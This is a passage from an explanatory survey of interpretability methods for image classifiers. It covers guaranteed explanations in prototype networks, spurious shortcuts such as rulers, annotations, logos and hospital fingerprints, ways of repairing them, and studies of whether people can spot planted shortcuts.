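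A second version uses the geometry of the latent space. Its facts are distances between particular patches and particular prototypes. If a patch $z$ lies at a known distance from prototype $p_j$, the triangle inequality limits its distance from any other prototype $p_i$:

$$|d(z, p_j) - d(p_j, p_i)| \;\le\; d(z, p_i) \;\le\; d(z, p_j) + d(p_j, p_i).$$

The distances between prototypes are fixed after training, so anyone with the model can compute them. Suppose a patch is 1 unit from prototype A, and A is 5 units from prototype B. The patch must then be between 4 and 6 units from B. ProtoPNet's formula converts a distance of 1 into a similarity of about 0.69, and distances of 4 and 6 into about 0.06 and 0.03. Knowing the patch's distance from A therefore nearly rules out a strong match with B.

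The method adds such patch–prototype pairs until the bounds exclude every rival class. It then tries removing each pair and keeps only those required for the guarantee. A variant combines a patch's distances from several prototypes, since a patch at known distances from two prototypes must lie where two spheres meet.

### How many comparisons a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average size of a guaranteed explanation for correct and wrong predictions. The pair counts use the triangle inequality.

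| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | Top prototypes, correct | Top prototypes, wrong | Pairs, correct | Pairs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 100 | 8.8 | none sampled | 6.2 | none sampled |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
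| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,633.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

MNIST was the only dataset where ten prototypes were enough on average to settle the prediction. On CUB200, a correct prediction needed 217, far more than a reader would look through for one bird. The geometric method gave much shorter explanations on the two CIFAR datasets, where the network treats the whole image as one patch. On CUB200, each image has 49 patches, and a wrong prediction needed all 98,000 possible pairs of patch and prototype.

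Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations for these models are misleading, meaning that the displayed prototypes don't logically guarantee the label. This doesn't show that real photographs with the same display often get different labels. The bounds allow combinations of activations that perhaps no photograph would produce, so a shorter display might be enough in practice. Card and colleagues' results show how much reliability in practice can differ from a logical guarantee, since ten cases usually reproduced the full vote without guaranteeing it.

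Explanation size differs between correct and wrong predictions, and Soria and colleagues suggest using it as a sign of uncertainty. When a network scores one class only slightly above the others, it needs tighter bounds to exclude them, and such narrow leads are probably more common among its mistakes. The evidence for the largest differences is limited, though, because they computed the pair counts on only five images per class for every dataset except CIFAR-10.

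### Other similarity functions

The geometric bounds in the 2025 paper require straight-line distance, but many newer prototype networks measure similarity differently. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L2*, extend the method to four other designs:

- **Cosine similarity**, as in TesNet. One minus the cosine similarity doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but the angle between two embeddings does. If a patch is 20° from one prototype, which is 70° from another, the patch is between 50° and 90° from the other, and their cosine similarity is between 0 and 0.64.
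- **Shared similarity**, as in PIP-Net. The similarities of each patch to all the prototypes add up to 1. If the displayed prototypes account for 0.9, no hidden prototype can score more than 0.1 on that patch.
- **Gaussian similarity**, in which each prototype has its own spread. The method converts each similarity into an ordinary distance, computes the bounds, and converts them back.
- **Focal similarity**, as in ProtoPool. A prototype's activation is its highest similarity to any patch minus its average over all patches, so bounds on the individual similarities also give bounds on the activation.

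The number of top prototypes needed to guarantee a prediction varied widely by architecture. On CUB200, the average was 314 for ProtoPNet, 95 for the Gaussian network, 67 for ProtoPool, 58 for TesNet and 18 for PIP-Net. PIP-Net was 82.7% accurate, close to ProtoPNet's 83.9%. Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's low number to its final layer, which has no negative weights and many zeros, so most prototypes can't affect a given class. The standard deviation for PIP-Net was 38, so some images needed many more than 18 prototypes. The geometric methods ran out of time on CUB200 for TesNet and the Gaussian network.

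PIP-Net's result suggests that designers can make the displayed cases enough, or nearly enough, to determine the prediction without losing much accuracy. The faithfulness of the last step therefore depends partly on the design.

### What the prototypes stand for

A sufficient explanation still doesn't tell us what the prototypes respond to. In the penguin example, the names "royal beak" and "emperor yellow neck patch" only help the reader. Soria and colleagues point out that training neither uses nor produces these names, and that nothing currently links prototypes directly to human concepts. The guarantee depends only on the activations, the distances and the final weights, so renaming a prototype doesn't change the proof.

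An explanation in terms of the input would at least refer to something visible. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* gives an example with a nearest-neighbor classifier that compares digits pixel by pixel. Changing 13 of 784 pixels turns a 4 into a 9, and a reader can see which 13. Proving a similar result through a deep encoder takes much more computation, which is one reason Soria and colleagues work in the latent space. They also argue that single pixels are the wrong unit for a human reader. But a person can't tell whether another photograph meets a condition on the latent space just by looking at it, because checking requires running the encoder.

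Suppose the "royal beak" prototype actually responds to the pebbles that royal penguins stood on in the training photographs. The activations of 8 and 3 would still guarantee "royal penguin" for any photograph that produced them, including one of an emperor penguin seen from behind on the same pebbles.

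## What happens when the retrieved neighbors share a spurious feature with the query?

When a query and its neighbors share a spurious feature, the display can make a shortcut look like sound evidence. In the skin-lesion example, an encoder that responds strongly to rulers gives photographs with rulers similar embeddings. A new photograph with a ruler therefore has neighbors with rulers, and it gets the label most of them have, "malignant". If the lesion is malignant, the prediction is correct and the neighbors are real cases of the right disease, even though the encoder matched them on the ruler. Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, similarly warn that visual confirmation bias can reinforce a false sense of security about prototype networks.

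The shortcut depends on both the encoder and the store. Rulers correlate with malignancy in the stored cases, but the encoder's sensitivity to rulers comes from its own training, which may have used different images and no labels. A previously harmless sensitivity can therefore cause errors once someone pairs the encoder with a store where rulers correlate with a diagnosis.

Ordinary test accuracy hides the problem because the test cases usually come from the same source as the stored ones. If 90% of photographs of malignant lesions and 10% of photographs of benign ones include a ruler, a vote that depended only on the ruler would be right 90% of the time on a test set with those proportions. It would label every lesion malignant at a clinic that always uses rulers and miss every cancer at a clinic that never does.

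### X-rays matched by their annotations

In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in encoders trained without class labels. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where several of the team work.

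The first experiment imitated the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when positive X-rays were scarce. Kauffmann and colleagues combined 2,597 older chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all negative, with 535 from a GitHub collection, 342 of them positive. Every positive image therefore came from GitHub, and 93% of the negatives came from the NIH. The encoder was PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions.

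The BiLRP method traces the similarity score of two images back to pairs of regions in them. For pairs of COVID-positive X-rays, it traced the score to text annotations that appeared in both images. The match was correct, since both patients had COVID-19, but the text was not a sign of the disease.

A classifier built on these embeddings reached 88.6% balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative cases. But it misclassified 40% of the GitHub negatives as positive and none of the NIH negatives. The test set held 25 GitHub negatives and 45 NIH negatives, so the overall false positive rate was only 14%. In the training data, the NIH supplied 94% of the negatives. A test set with that mix would have shown a false positive rate of about 2.5%, which would have made the problem easy to miss.

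Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the false positives to the annotations on the images, which differed between the GitHub negatives and the NIH negatives. The classifier therefore had little basis for classifying the GitHub images as negative. Other differences between the sources may also have contributed, because the GitHub images came from many places and the NIH images from a single hospital.

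### Trucks with logos and fish with people

The truck experiment isolates the feature better because Kauffmann and colleagues changed only one thing in each picture. They trained classifiers to distinguish eight ImageNet classes of truck. BiLRP had traced CLIP's similarity between two garbage trucks to a text logo in the lower left corner of both photographs. When they added such a logo to every test image, accuracy with CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Of the errors on these images, 55.1% were other trucks classified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other encoders.

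They also tested on 16 kinds of fish. Some species often appear in an angler's hands, so a person in the picture helps predict the species. For the test, they kept only images with people and reweighted the classes to make a person's presence less informative. The table gives accuracy in percent. SimCLR and BarlowTwins are self-supervised encoders, and the supervised encoder learned from ImageNet's labels.

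| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on every image | Fish, original | Fish, only images with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| BarlowTwins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

The encoders differ because their training rewards different features. For CLIP, text or a face in a picture often helps identify the right caption. SimCLR and BarlowTwins learn to match different crops of the same picture. A person in the middle tends to appear in both crops, which is enough to match them without using the fish. Crops often remove the logo because it sits in a corner, and it had little effect on these two encoders.

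SimCLR's drop is hard to interpret on its own, because its accuracy was just as low (78.4%) on images without people. The pattern of errors is clearer. On the images with people, more than 70% of SimCLR's and BarlowTwins's errors were predictions of one of the six species most often photographed with a person, compared with 55.4% for the supervised encoder.

### From linear classifiers to neighbor voting

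All the classifiers in the X-ray, truck and fish experiments were linear, so the results don't directly measure what a neighbor vote would do. The step to neighbor voting is an inference from the shared embeddings. For the X-rays, Kauffmann and colleagues make the connection explicit by rewriting the classifier's score as a sum over the training cases:

$$S(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i \, f(x)^\top f(x_i) + b.$$

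Each term contains the dot product of the query's embedding and a training case's embedding, the same similarity that BiLRP traced to the annotations. Training sets the weights $\alpha_i$ and the constant $b$.

A neighbor vote could do better or worse than a linear classifier. It could do worse because it must use the metric as it is, while a linear classifier can learn to ignore the directions in the latent space that respond to text, provided the training data include enough counterexamples. It could do better because it depends only on the closest cases. If the store has a few GitHub negatives with the same kind of annotation as the query, those may be the nearest neighbors, and the vote would then be correct.

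### Neighbors from the same hospital

In pathology, differences in staining and scanning give each medical center's slides a recognizable appearance, which can affect which neighbors are retrieved. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, collected 2,000 small images of five cancer types from five medical centers and embedded them with ten pathology encoders. With every encoder except Virchow2, the 50 nearest neighbors of an image were more likely to share its medical center than its cancer type.

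They then examined the mistakes of a plain neighbor vote on breast and colon cancer, the two types with images from all five hospitals. For each mistake, they looked at the neighbors that had voted for the wrong label. If the hospital didn't matter, about one in five of those neighbors would come from the query's own hospital. With the encoder Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did. This shows that a shared hospital can bring in neighbors with the wrong diagnosis, but the figure covers only the errors, so it doesn't mean that the hospital decided every vote.

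Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, explain how a classifier can be accurate even when its encoder also captures a spurious feature. They tested 20 pathology encoders on 20,400 images of lymph nodes, some with tumors. A neighbor vote identified tumors with a balanced accuracy of 93% to 99%, and the same method identified the hospital with 91% to 100%. The embeddings therefore contain both kinds of information, and we can't tell from the tumor accuracy which has more influence on the vote when they conflict.

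Grisi and colleagues compared two distances for each image. One was the average distance to the five nearest images with the same tissue label from other hospitals. The other was the average distance to the five nearest images with the opposite label from the same hospital. If the second distance is no greater than the first, a shared hospital brings images at least as close together as a shared diagnosis does. This was true of 9.2% of images with the best encoder on this measure, GenBio-PathFM, and 99.3% with the worst, Hibou-L. Yet the vote with Hibou-L still identified tumors with 97.1% balanced accuracy.

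Hibou-L's accuracy was high because the nearest neighbors usually matched the query in both label and hospital. A tumor image from one hospital retrieved other tumor images from that hospital, so the vote gave the right label. Across the dataset, the first neighbor that matched in only one of the two was typically about the 149th, and the vote used only the nearest 11.

This protection disappears when the store has no such images. Suppose a hospital has contributed only images of healthy tissue, and its first tumor image arrives. The closest images would probably be of healthy tissue from the same hospital, and all would vote "healthy". analytica-world's *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue* describes a similar error, in which a model classified a clearly malignant sample as healthy because its hospital had sent almost only healthy samples. The article doesn't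 specify whether that model used neighbor voting.

The same reasoning suggests adding the missing combinations to the store, which leaves the encoder unchanged. In the lesion example, the query (0.1, 1) was a harmless-looking lesion with a ruler. If the store also held two benign lesions with rulers, at (0.2, 1) and (0.0, 1), both would be at distance 0.1 from the query and the prediction would be benign, whatever weight the metric gave to the ruler. But this repair works only if the metric still gives some weight to the lesion, and it cannot include cases from a hospital that has not yet sent any.

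Researchers who build search engines for medical images have started to treat this as a design problem. *Acquisition of interpretable domain information during brain MR image harmonization* (2025) lists insensitivity to the scanner and imaging protocol as a requirement for a practical search engine for brain scans. In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built a public benchmark called PathoROB from images covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers, and found weaknesses in all 20 encoders they tested. The journal version (2026) includes case retrieval among its tests.

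### Irrelevant detail in plain pixel distances

A similarity measure can depend on irrelevant features even without an encoder. Kauffmann and colleagues built a simple detector of manufacturing defects, D2Neighbors, which compares images pixel by pixel. It stores pictures $u_j$ of faultless products and gives a new picture $x$ the score

$$o(x) = \operatorname{softmin}_j \lVert x - u_j \rVert^2.$$

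The softmin is a smooth version of the minimum, so the score is roughly the squared distance to the nearest stored pictures. A picture with a score above a set threshold counts as defective. The decision still depends on distances to stored pictures, but there is no vote.

The detector worked well on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood, with an average F1 score of 0.92. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed defects and false alarms. Kauffmann and colleagues then traced the detector's score for each image back to the pixels. Much of the score came from the defect, but some came from fine detail all over the picture, such as the wood grain, the toothbrush bristles and specks on the pill.

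They next changed the software that shrinks each photograph before the comparison. The new method also smooths the picture, which improves the image and removes fine noise. The detector then missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and F1 fell to 0.80. A made-up example shows why. If a defect adds 6 to the score and noise adds 5, the total of 11 exceeds a threshold of 10. After smoothing, the noise adds only 1, and the total of 7 falls below the threshold, even though the defect is still visible.

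The effect depended on the distance formula. When the detector summed absolute differences between pixels instead of squared ones, F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.74. Squaring gives more weight to a few large differences, such as those caused by a crack, and less to many small ones. PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares embeddings of image patches with stored ones, also did worse, with F1 falling from 0.92 to 0.85. Its worst result was on toothbrushes, where F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

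The researchers fixed this by blurring every picture before training and testing. With blurring, D2Neighbors scored 0.93 after the change of software and PatchCore scored 0.96. So a readable formula doesn't prevent a shortcut, but it made this one easier to diagnose, because the researchers could divide each distance exactly into contributions from coarse and fine detail.

### Removing the feature from the encoder

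To reduce CLIP's response to logos, Kauffmann and colleagues edited the encoder itself. They removed the early-layer feature maps that respond most to text. Each feature map records where in the picture one learned filter responds. The table gives the truck classifier's accuracy in percent.

| Feature maps removed | Original images | Logo on every image |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
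| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps almost eliminated the effect of the logo without reducing accuracy, while removing 20 also discarded useful information. A repair to the encoder carries over to every classifier that uses it, including retrieval classifiers. But someone must first know which feature to remove, and that depends on the task, since text that distracts from telling trucks apart is useful for sorting road signs. The fish problem would probably be harder to fix this way, because SimCLR and BarlowTwins responded only weakly to the fish, and removing their response to people wouldn't strengthen their response to the fish.

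More training can change the encoder more thoroughly. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) trained ten pathology encoders further to make them less sensitive to stains and scanners. Their average score on PathoROB's robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The index compares the number of neighbors that share the query's tissue type but not its hospital with the number that share its hospital but not its tissue type. A higher score means that biology matters more.

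The index rose from 0.47 to 0.81 for Phikon-v2, the encoder with the extreme result in de Jong and colleagues' test. Before the extra training, its embeddings of lymph-node images clustered by hospital, regardless of whether a tumor was present. Afterward, they clustered by tumor presence and not by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had contributed to the extra training. On a separate set of tasks, neighbor voting became more accurate for seven of the ten encoders and slightly less accurate for the other three.

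These gains warrant caution. The researchers work at Waiv, a company that has released two of the improved encoders. The index also ignores any image whose neighbors each match it in both respects or in neither. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10% to 46% of the lymph-node images counted toward the index for the original encoders. Some encoders also improved much less than others. The older Phikon's score on the lymph-node images rose only from 0.01 to 0.24. Kömen and colleagues found that more robust encoders and corrections after training considerably reduced the risk of diagnostic errors but didn't eliminate it.

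### Deleting bad prototypes

In a prototype network, a spurious feature can become a prototype of its own, which gives people something specific to reject. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, use this in a procedure called ProtoPDebug. A person looks at each prototype together with the training images that activate it most, and marks the ones that respond to something irrelevant. The program saves the offending patches as forbidden examples. It then trains the network further with an added penalty:

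$$\ell_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{v} \sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\; q \in F_y} \operatorname{act}(p, q).$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ is the set of prototypes for class $y$, $F_y$ is the set of forbidden patches for that class, and $\operatorname{act}(p, q)$ is the activation of prototype $p$ on patch $q$. The penalty is large when any prototype still responds to a forbidden patch. A second term rewards the network for keeping prototypes that the person marked as good. The cycle repeats until the person finds nothing more to reject.

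In a controlled test, Bontempelli and colleagues added colored squares to the training pictures of three of five bird species, with a different color for each species. The test pictures had no squares, and an ordinary ProtoPNet did badly on them. ProtoPDebug, given one forbidden example for each square, matched a network trained on clean pictures. An earlier method that required people to mark the irrelevant pixels did not match that network, even when every training picture was marked.

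Natural shortcuts took more work to correct. On five bird species with distinctive backgrounds, the first prototypes included branches and sky. After people rejected the branches for one species, the network learned a prototype for a chain that appeared in that species' pictures. People accepted every prototype only after two rounds of corrections, and the average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.62. On COVID-19 X-rays from sources not used in training, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54, a large improvement but still a poor result for a diagnostic test.

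ProtoPDebug must retrain the network after each round of feedback. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, avoid this by keeping the encoder and the prototypes fixed. Their tool, Proto-RSet, computes a large set of final layers that perform about equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the tool switches to a final layer that gives it zero weight. In a study with 31 people, the network had learned to recognize colored squares that the researchers had added to pictures of 100 bird species. Participants, who knew they were looking for squares, removed 81 prototypes on average, and accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. Setting the weights of the rejected prototypes to zero without otherwise changing the final layer lowered accuracy by 6.4 points. Proto-RSet took about 2 minutes to run, compared with 94 for ProtoPDebug.

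Proto-RSet doesn't change the encoder, so the learned similarity metric stays the same. If one prototype is removed but another responds to the same spurious feature, the classifier can rely on that one instead. In one of Donnelly and colleagues' examples, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another, though the two looked fairly different.

Donnelly and colleagues also tried the tool on a skin-lesion classifier with 21 prototypes. Ten either focused on something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tool warned that removing the tenth, which seemed to respond to something irrelevant, would greatly reduce performance. When they removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They treat the warning as protection against an unreasonable request. But the test images came from the same collection as the training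 images, so a prototype that captured a shortcut could have mattered as much to test accuracy as one that captured a real sign of disease.

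## Can people discover an unknown shortcut from the training examples they are shown?

The people who removed colored squares from the bird classifier of Donnelly and colleagues knew to look for squares, but someone inspecting a new model usually gets no such hint. Experiments suggest that people often miss a shortcut they don't already suspect, even when the training examples they are shown contain evidence of it. Most of these experiments tested explanations of ordinary classifiers rather than retrieval classifiers, so some of the results apply to neighbor voting only by analogy.

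### Planting a shortcut

When a shortcut arises naturally, researchers rarely know for certain what the model relies on. They can avoid this problem by planting one:

1. They add an artifact, such as a hospital's tag, to the training images of one class.
2. They train one model on the altered images and a second, normal model for comparison.
3. They check that the first model relies on the artifact and that the second doesn't.
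4. They test whether explanations of the two models would reveal the problem to someone who doesn't know about the artifact.

The check in step 3 matters because a model can ignore an artifact even when the artifact predicts the class. If people saw nothing wrong with such a model, that wouldn't count against the explanation.

Some experiments also vary the strength of the shortcut. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) uses pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs. A colored patch, the type of background or an overall tint matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. One test set keeps the same correlation and another assigns these features at random, so comparing accuracy on the two shows how much the model depends on the shortcut.

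### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used this design with three sets of images: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The planted artifact was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. The tag and stripes are easy to see, but the blur is subtle enough that the paper calls it non-visible.

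To verify that a model relied on the artifact, they calculated a spurious score. If the artifact marks class $j$, the score is

$$P\big(\text{model predicts } j \text{ after the artifact is added} \;\big|\; \text{model did not predict } j \text{ before}\big).$$

Suppose a model assigns 200 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, the group the tag marks. If adding the tag changes 180 of those predictions to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if it scored above 0.85 on any artifact, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 on all three artifacts for every class. Their results therefore concern models that depend on the artifact almost completely or hardly at all.

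They then compared explanations in three ways:

- **The known-signal measure** compares the spurious model's explanation of an image that has the artifact with the correct explanation, which points only to the artifact. High similarity is good.
- **The cause-for-concern measure** compares the two models' explanations of clean images. High similarity is bad, because a person who sees only clean images gets no warning.
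- **The false-alarm measure** compares the two models' explanations of images that have the artifact. High similarity is bad here too, because the explanation may blame the artifact even when the model ignores it.

They tested three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that matter most to a prediction. TCAV, a concept-based method, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Training-point ranking lists the training cases that most influenced a prediction.

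Heatmaps could confirm a visible artifact but not a subtle one. On the hand X-rays, the known-signal similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the tag, depending on the method, and between 0.13 and 0.21 for the blur. The heatmaps also tended to highlight the tag when the model didn't use it.

For training-point ranking, the result depended on whether the query had the artifact. When it did, more of the top-ranked training cases also had the artifact under the spurious model than under the other model, and this held for all three artifacts. When the query was clean, a statistical test found no significant difference between the two models. But the test compared only how many of the top-ranked cases had the query's class, not what the images looked like, so a person might still have noticed something in them.

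### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

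| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People who saw training examples gave both the spurious model and the normal model a median rating of 3. People who saw no explanation gave the spurious model a 4. The examples seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the two models apart, even when they knew a shortcut was possible.

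Heatmaps and concept scores did slightly better. People who saw either one without a warning gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, one point lower than the normal model. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the spurious model conclusively. Only the group that received both the warning and the concept scores rejected it. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so the study could have missed small effects.

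### Why a spurious model can pass the identical-class test

The same-class score comes from the identical-class test in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*. An explanation passes if the training case it ranks as most relevant has the same class as the model's prediction. The test is a minimum requirement for plausibility, because people might stop trusting a system that justified the label "cat" with a picture of a dog, even when the label was right. Averaged over the experiments, the nearest neighbor by cosine similarity in the network's last hidden layer passed 88.8% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the case ranked highest by influence function.

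Researchers still use the test. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024) adopts it as a basic check and notes that a random ranking would pass $1/C$ of the time if there are $C$ equally common classes.

A model that relies on a shortcut can easily pass this test. Suppose every pre-puberty X-ray in the store has a hospital tag, no other X-ray does, and the encoder responds only to the tag. The nearest neighbors of a tagged query are all pre-puberty cases, so every tagged query that the model labels "pre-puberty" passes. An encoder that compares bones might sometimes retrieve a hand from the next age group and fail, so it would score lower even though it is the better encoder. Adebayo and colleagues found that the same-class score rose for their spurious models, and they warned that the score could give "illusory confidence".

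Their version of the score compares the retrieved cases with the query's true class, while the original uses the predicted class. If someone pastes the tag onto a teenager's X-ray, the tag-based model predicts pre-puberty and retrieves pre-puberty cases. Those cases pass the original test but fail the one that uses true classes. However, the user can see this failure only if they know the correct label and have a query on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

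A stricter test from the same paper merges the original classes at random into two larger ones, trains a model on those, and requires the top case to share the query's original class. The cosine neighbors passed 63.6% of the time. This test could expose some shortcuts. For example, if a tag marked a merged class of cats and ships, a tagged cat might retrieve a tagged ship and fail the test. But the test requires finer labels than the classifier uses.

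### Influence functions and embedding neighbors

The training examples in Adebayo and colleagues' study were not embedding neighbors. An influence function estimates how the model's loss (its error, as training measures it) on a query would change if a training case counted for slightly more during training. The formula is

$$I(x, x_i) = -\,g(x)^\top H^{-1} g(x_i),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss, meaning how the loss on one case changes with each of the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Influence is about the effect of training on a case, while an embedding distance describes how the finished encoder represents two inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, presenting retrieval by a model's own embeddings as a report of similarity and not as a claim about training influence.

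The two can rank cases very differently. If we ignore $H$ and the sign, and the query's gradient has length 1, then a closely related training case that the model fits well might have a gradient of length 0.1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient, giving a product of 0.09. An unrelated case that the model fits badly might have a gradient of length 5 and a cosine of 0.05, giving a product of 0.25, so it ranks higher. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* attributes the poor results of influence functions to this effect, because they repeatedly selected a few training cases with very long gradients, whatever their class.

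In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training documents on seven language models and five tasks. The correlation between gradient-based rankings and rankings by embedding similarity was negligible. However, the embeddings came from separate networks and the tasks involved generating text, so the two kinds of ranking may agree more for an image classifier and its own embeddings.

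Adebayo and colleagues' rankings were probably closer to embedding neighbors than the name suggests. Influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, so they trained a linear model to imitate each network, using the network's embeddings from all layers compressed to 1,000 numbers. They then calculated influence on the linear model. For such a model, the product of two gradients splits into two factors:

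$$g(x)^\top g(x_i) = \big(r(x)^\top r(x_i)\big)\,\big(h(x)^\top h(x_i)\big).$$

Here $h$ is the compressed embedding, and $r$ lists the model's error for each class, which is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. The second factor is an embedding similarity, but the full influence formula also includes $H$, which mixes the factors, so the ranking isn't a neighbor search.

The dependence on the query should also apply to neighbor voting, where a display can reveal a shared tag only if the query has one. If an encoder places tagged and untagged X-rays far apart, an untagged query retrieves untagged neighbors, which don't reveal the problem. The ratings are harder to apply, because participants saw cases that hadn't voted on the label and that differed from those an embedding search would retrieve.

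If every pre-puberty case in the store has a tag, a pre-puberty X-ray without one may have no close neighbors from its own class. The vote would then probably be wrong, and someone who knew the correct age group could notice the error and look for its cause.

### Evidence that a trained classifier can use

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, asked whether explanations contain evidence of a shortcut, even if people can't see it. They added a small square, a stripe or random noise to simple computer-generated shapes. For each artifact, they trained 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without. They then trained a separate classifier to guess from an explanation which group its model belonged to, using 70 models from each group for training and the other 30 for testing.

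The Explainer Divergence Score is the detector's accuracy, so 50% means that it found no useful information. Cardozo and colleagues first derived a related quantity from information theory. For an ideal detector, the average loss in bits would be

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the two groups of explanations differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. They reported accuracy instead because real detectors were rarely good enough for the formula to hold.

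The table gives the scores, in percent, for explanations made up of influential training examples, which were again ranked by a gradient-based method. dSprites contains flat shapes and 3dshapes contains solid ones.

| Dataset | Artifact | All queries | Clean queries from the artifact's class | Clean queries from other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | square | 88.7 | 93.7 | 86.0 |
| dSprites | stripe | 88.1 | 89.2 | 82.9 |
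| dSprites | noise | 79.5 | 88.4 | 70.7 |
| 3dshapes | square | 67.5 | 81.7 | 61.5 |
| 3dshapes | stripe | 86.7 | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| 3dshapes | noise | 70.3 | 90.8 | 64.5 |

The high scores for clean queries from the artifact's class fit the example of the untagged pre-puberty X-ray. The scores in the last column are more surprising, since neither the query nor its class was related to the artifact. Cardozo and colleagues concluded that explanations often contain information about shortcuts that people can't perceive.

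Simple summaries can also miss this information. For the square on dSprites, the cause-for-concern measure here compared class labels and the presence of the artifact. For clean queries, it gave the two groups' examples a similarity of 0.991 out of a maximum of 1. The detector still identified the right group for at least 86% of clean queries.

This result is compatible with the user study. The detector had learned from explanations of 140 models, half of which had the shortcut it was looking for, so it had plenty of labeled examples of the artifact's effects even though nobody had described the artifact to it. A doctor or engineer usually has one model and no such collection.

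### Artifacts that people did find

People have found shortcuts by looking at embedding neighbors. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, studied a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Given a sentence saying that a man in a white and an orange shirt had jumped into the air, the model wrongly labeled "A man's feet are not touching the ground" a contradiction. The four nearest training examples they displayed all mentioned several colors and were labeled "contradiction". A separate method for scoring each word's importance confirmed that the model was using the color words.

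Rajani and colleagues then trained the model on additional examples that people had edited to reverse the label. The retrained model classified the jumping man example correctly, but the neighbors of a new error pointed to a different artifact, a link between the word "not" and the contradiction label.

Several things made this shortcut easier to find. The researchers were looking for artifacts, they started from known errors, and repeated color words are easy to spot in short sentences. They also had a second method to check their guess. Their study doesn't show that an ordinary user would have noticed the pattern in a single display.

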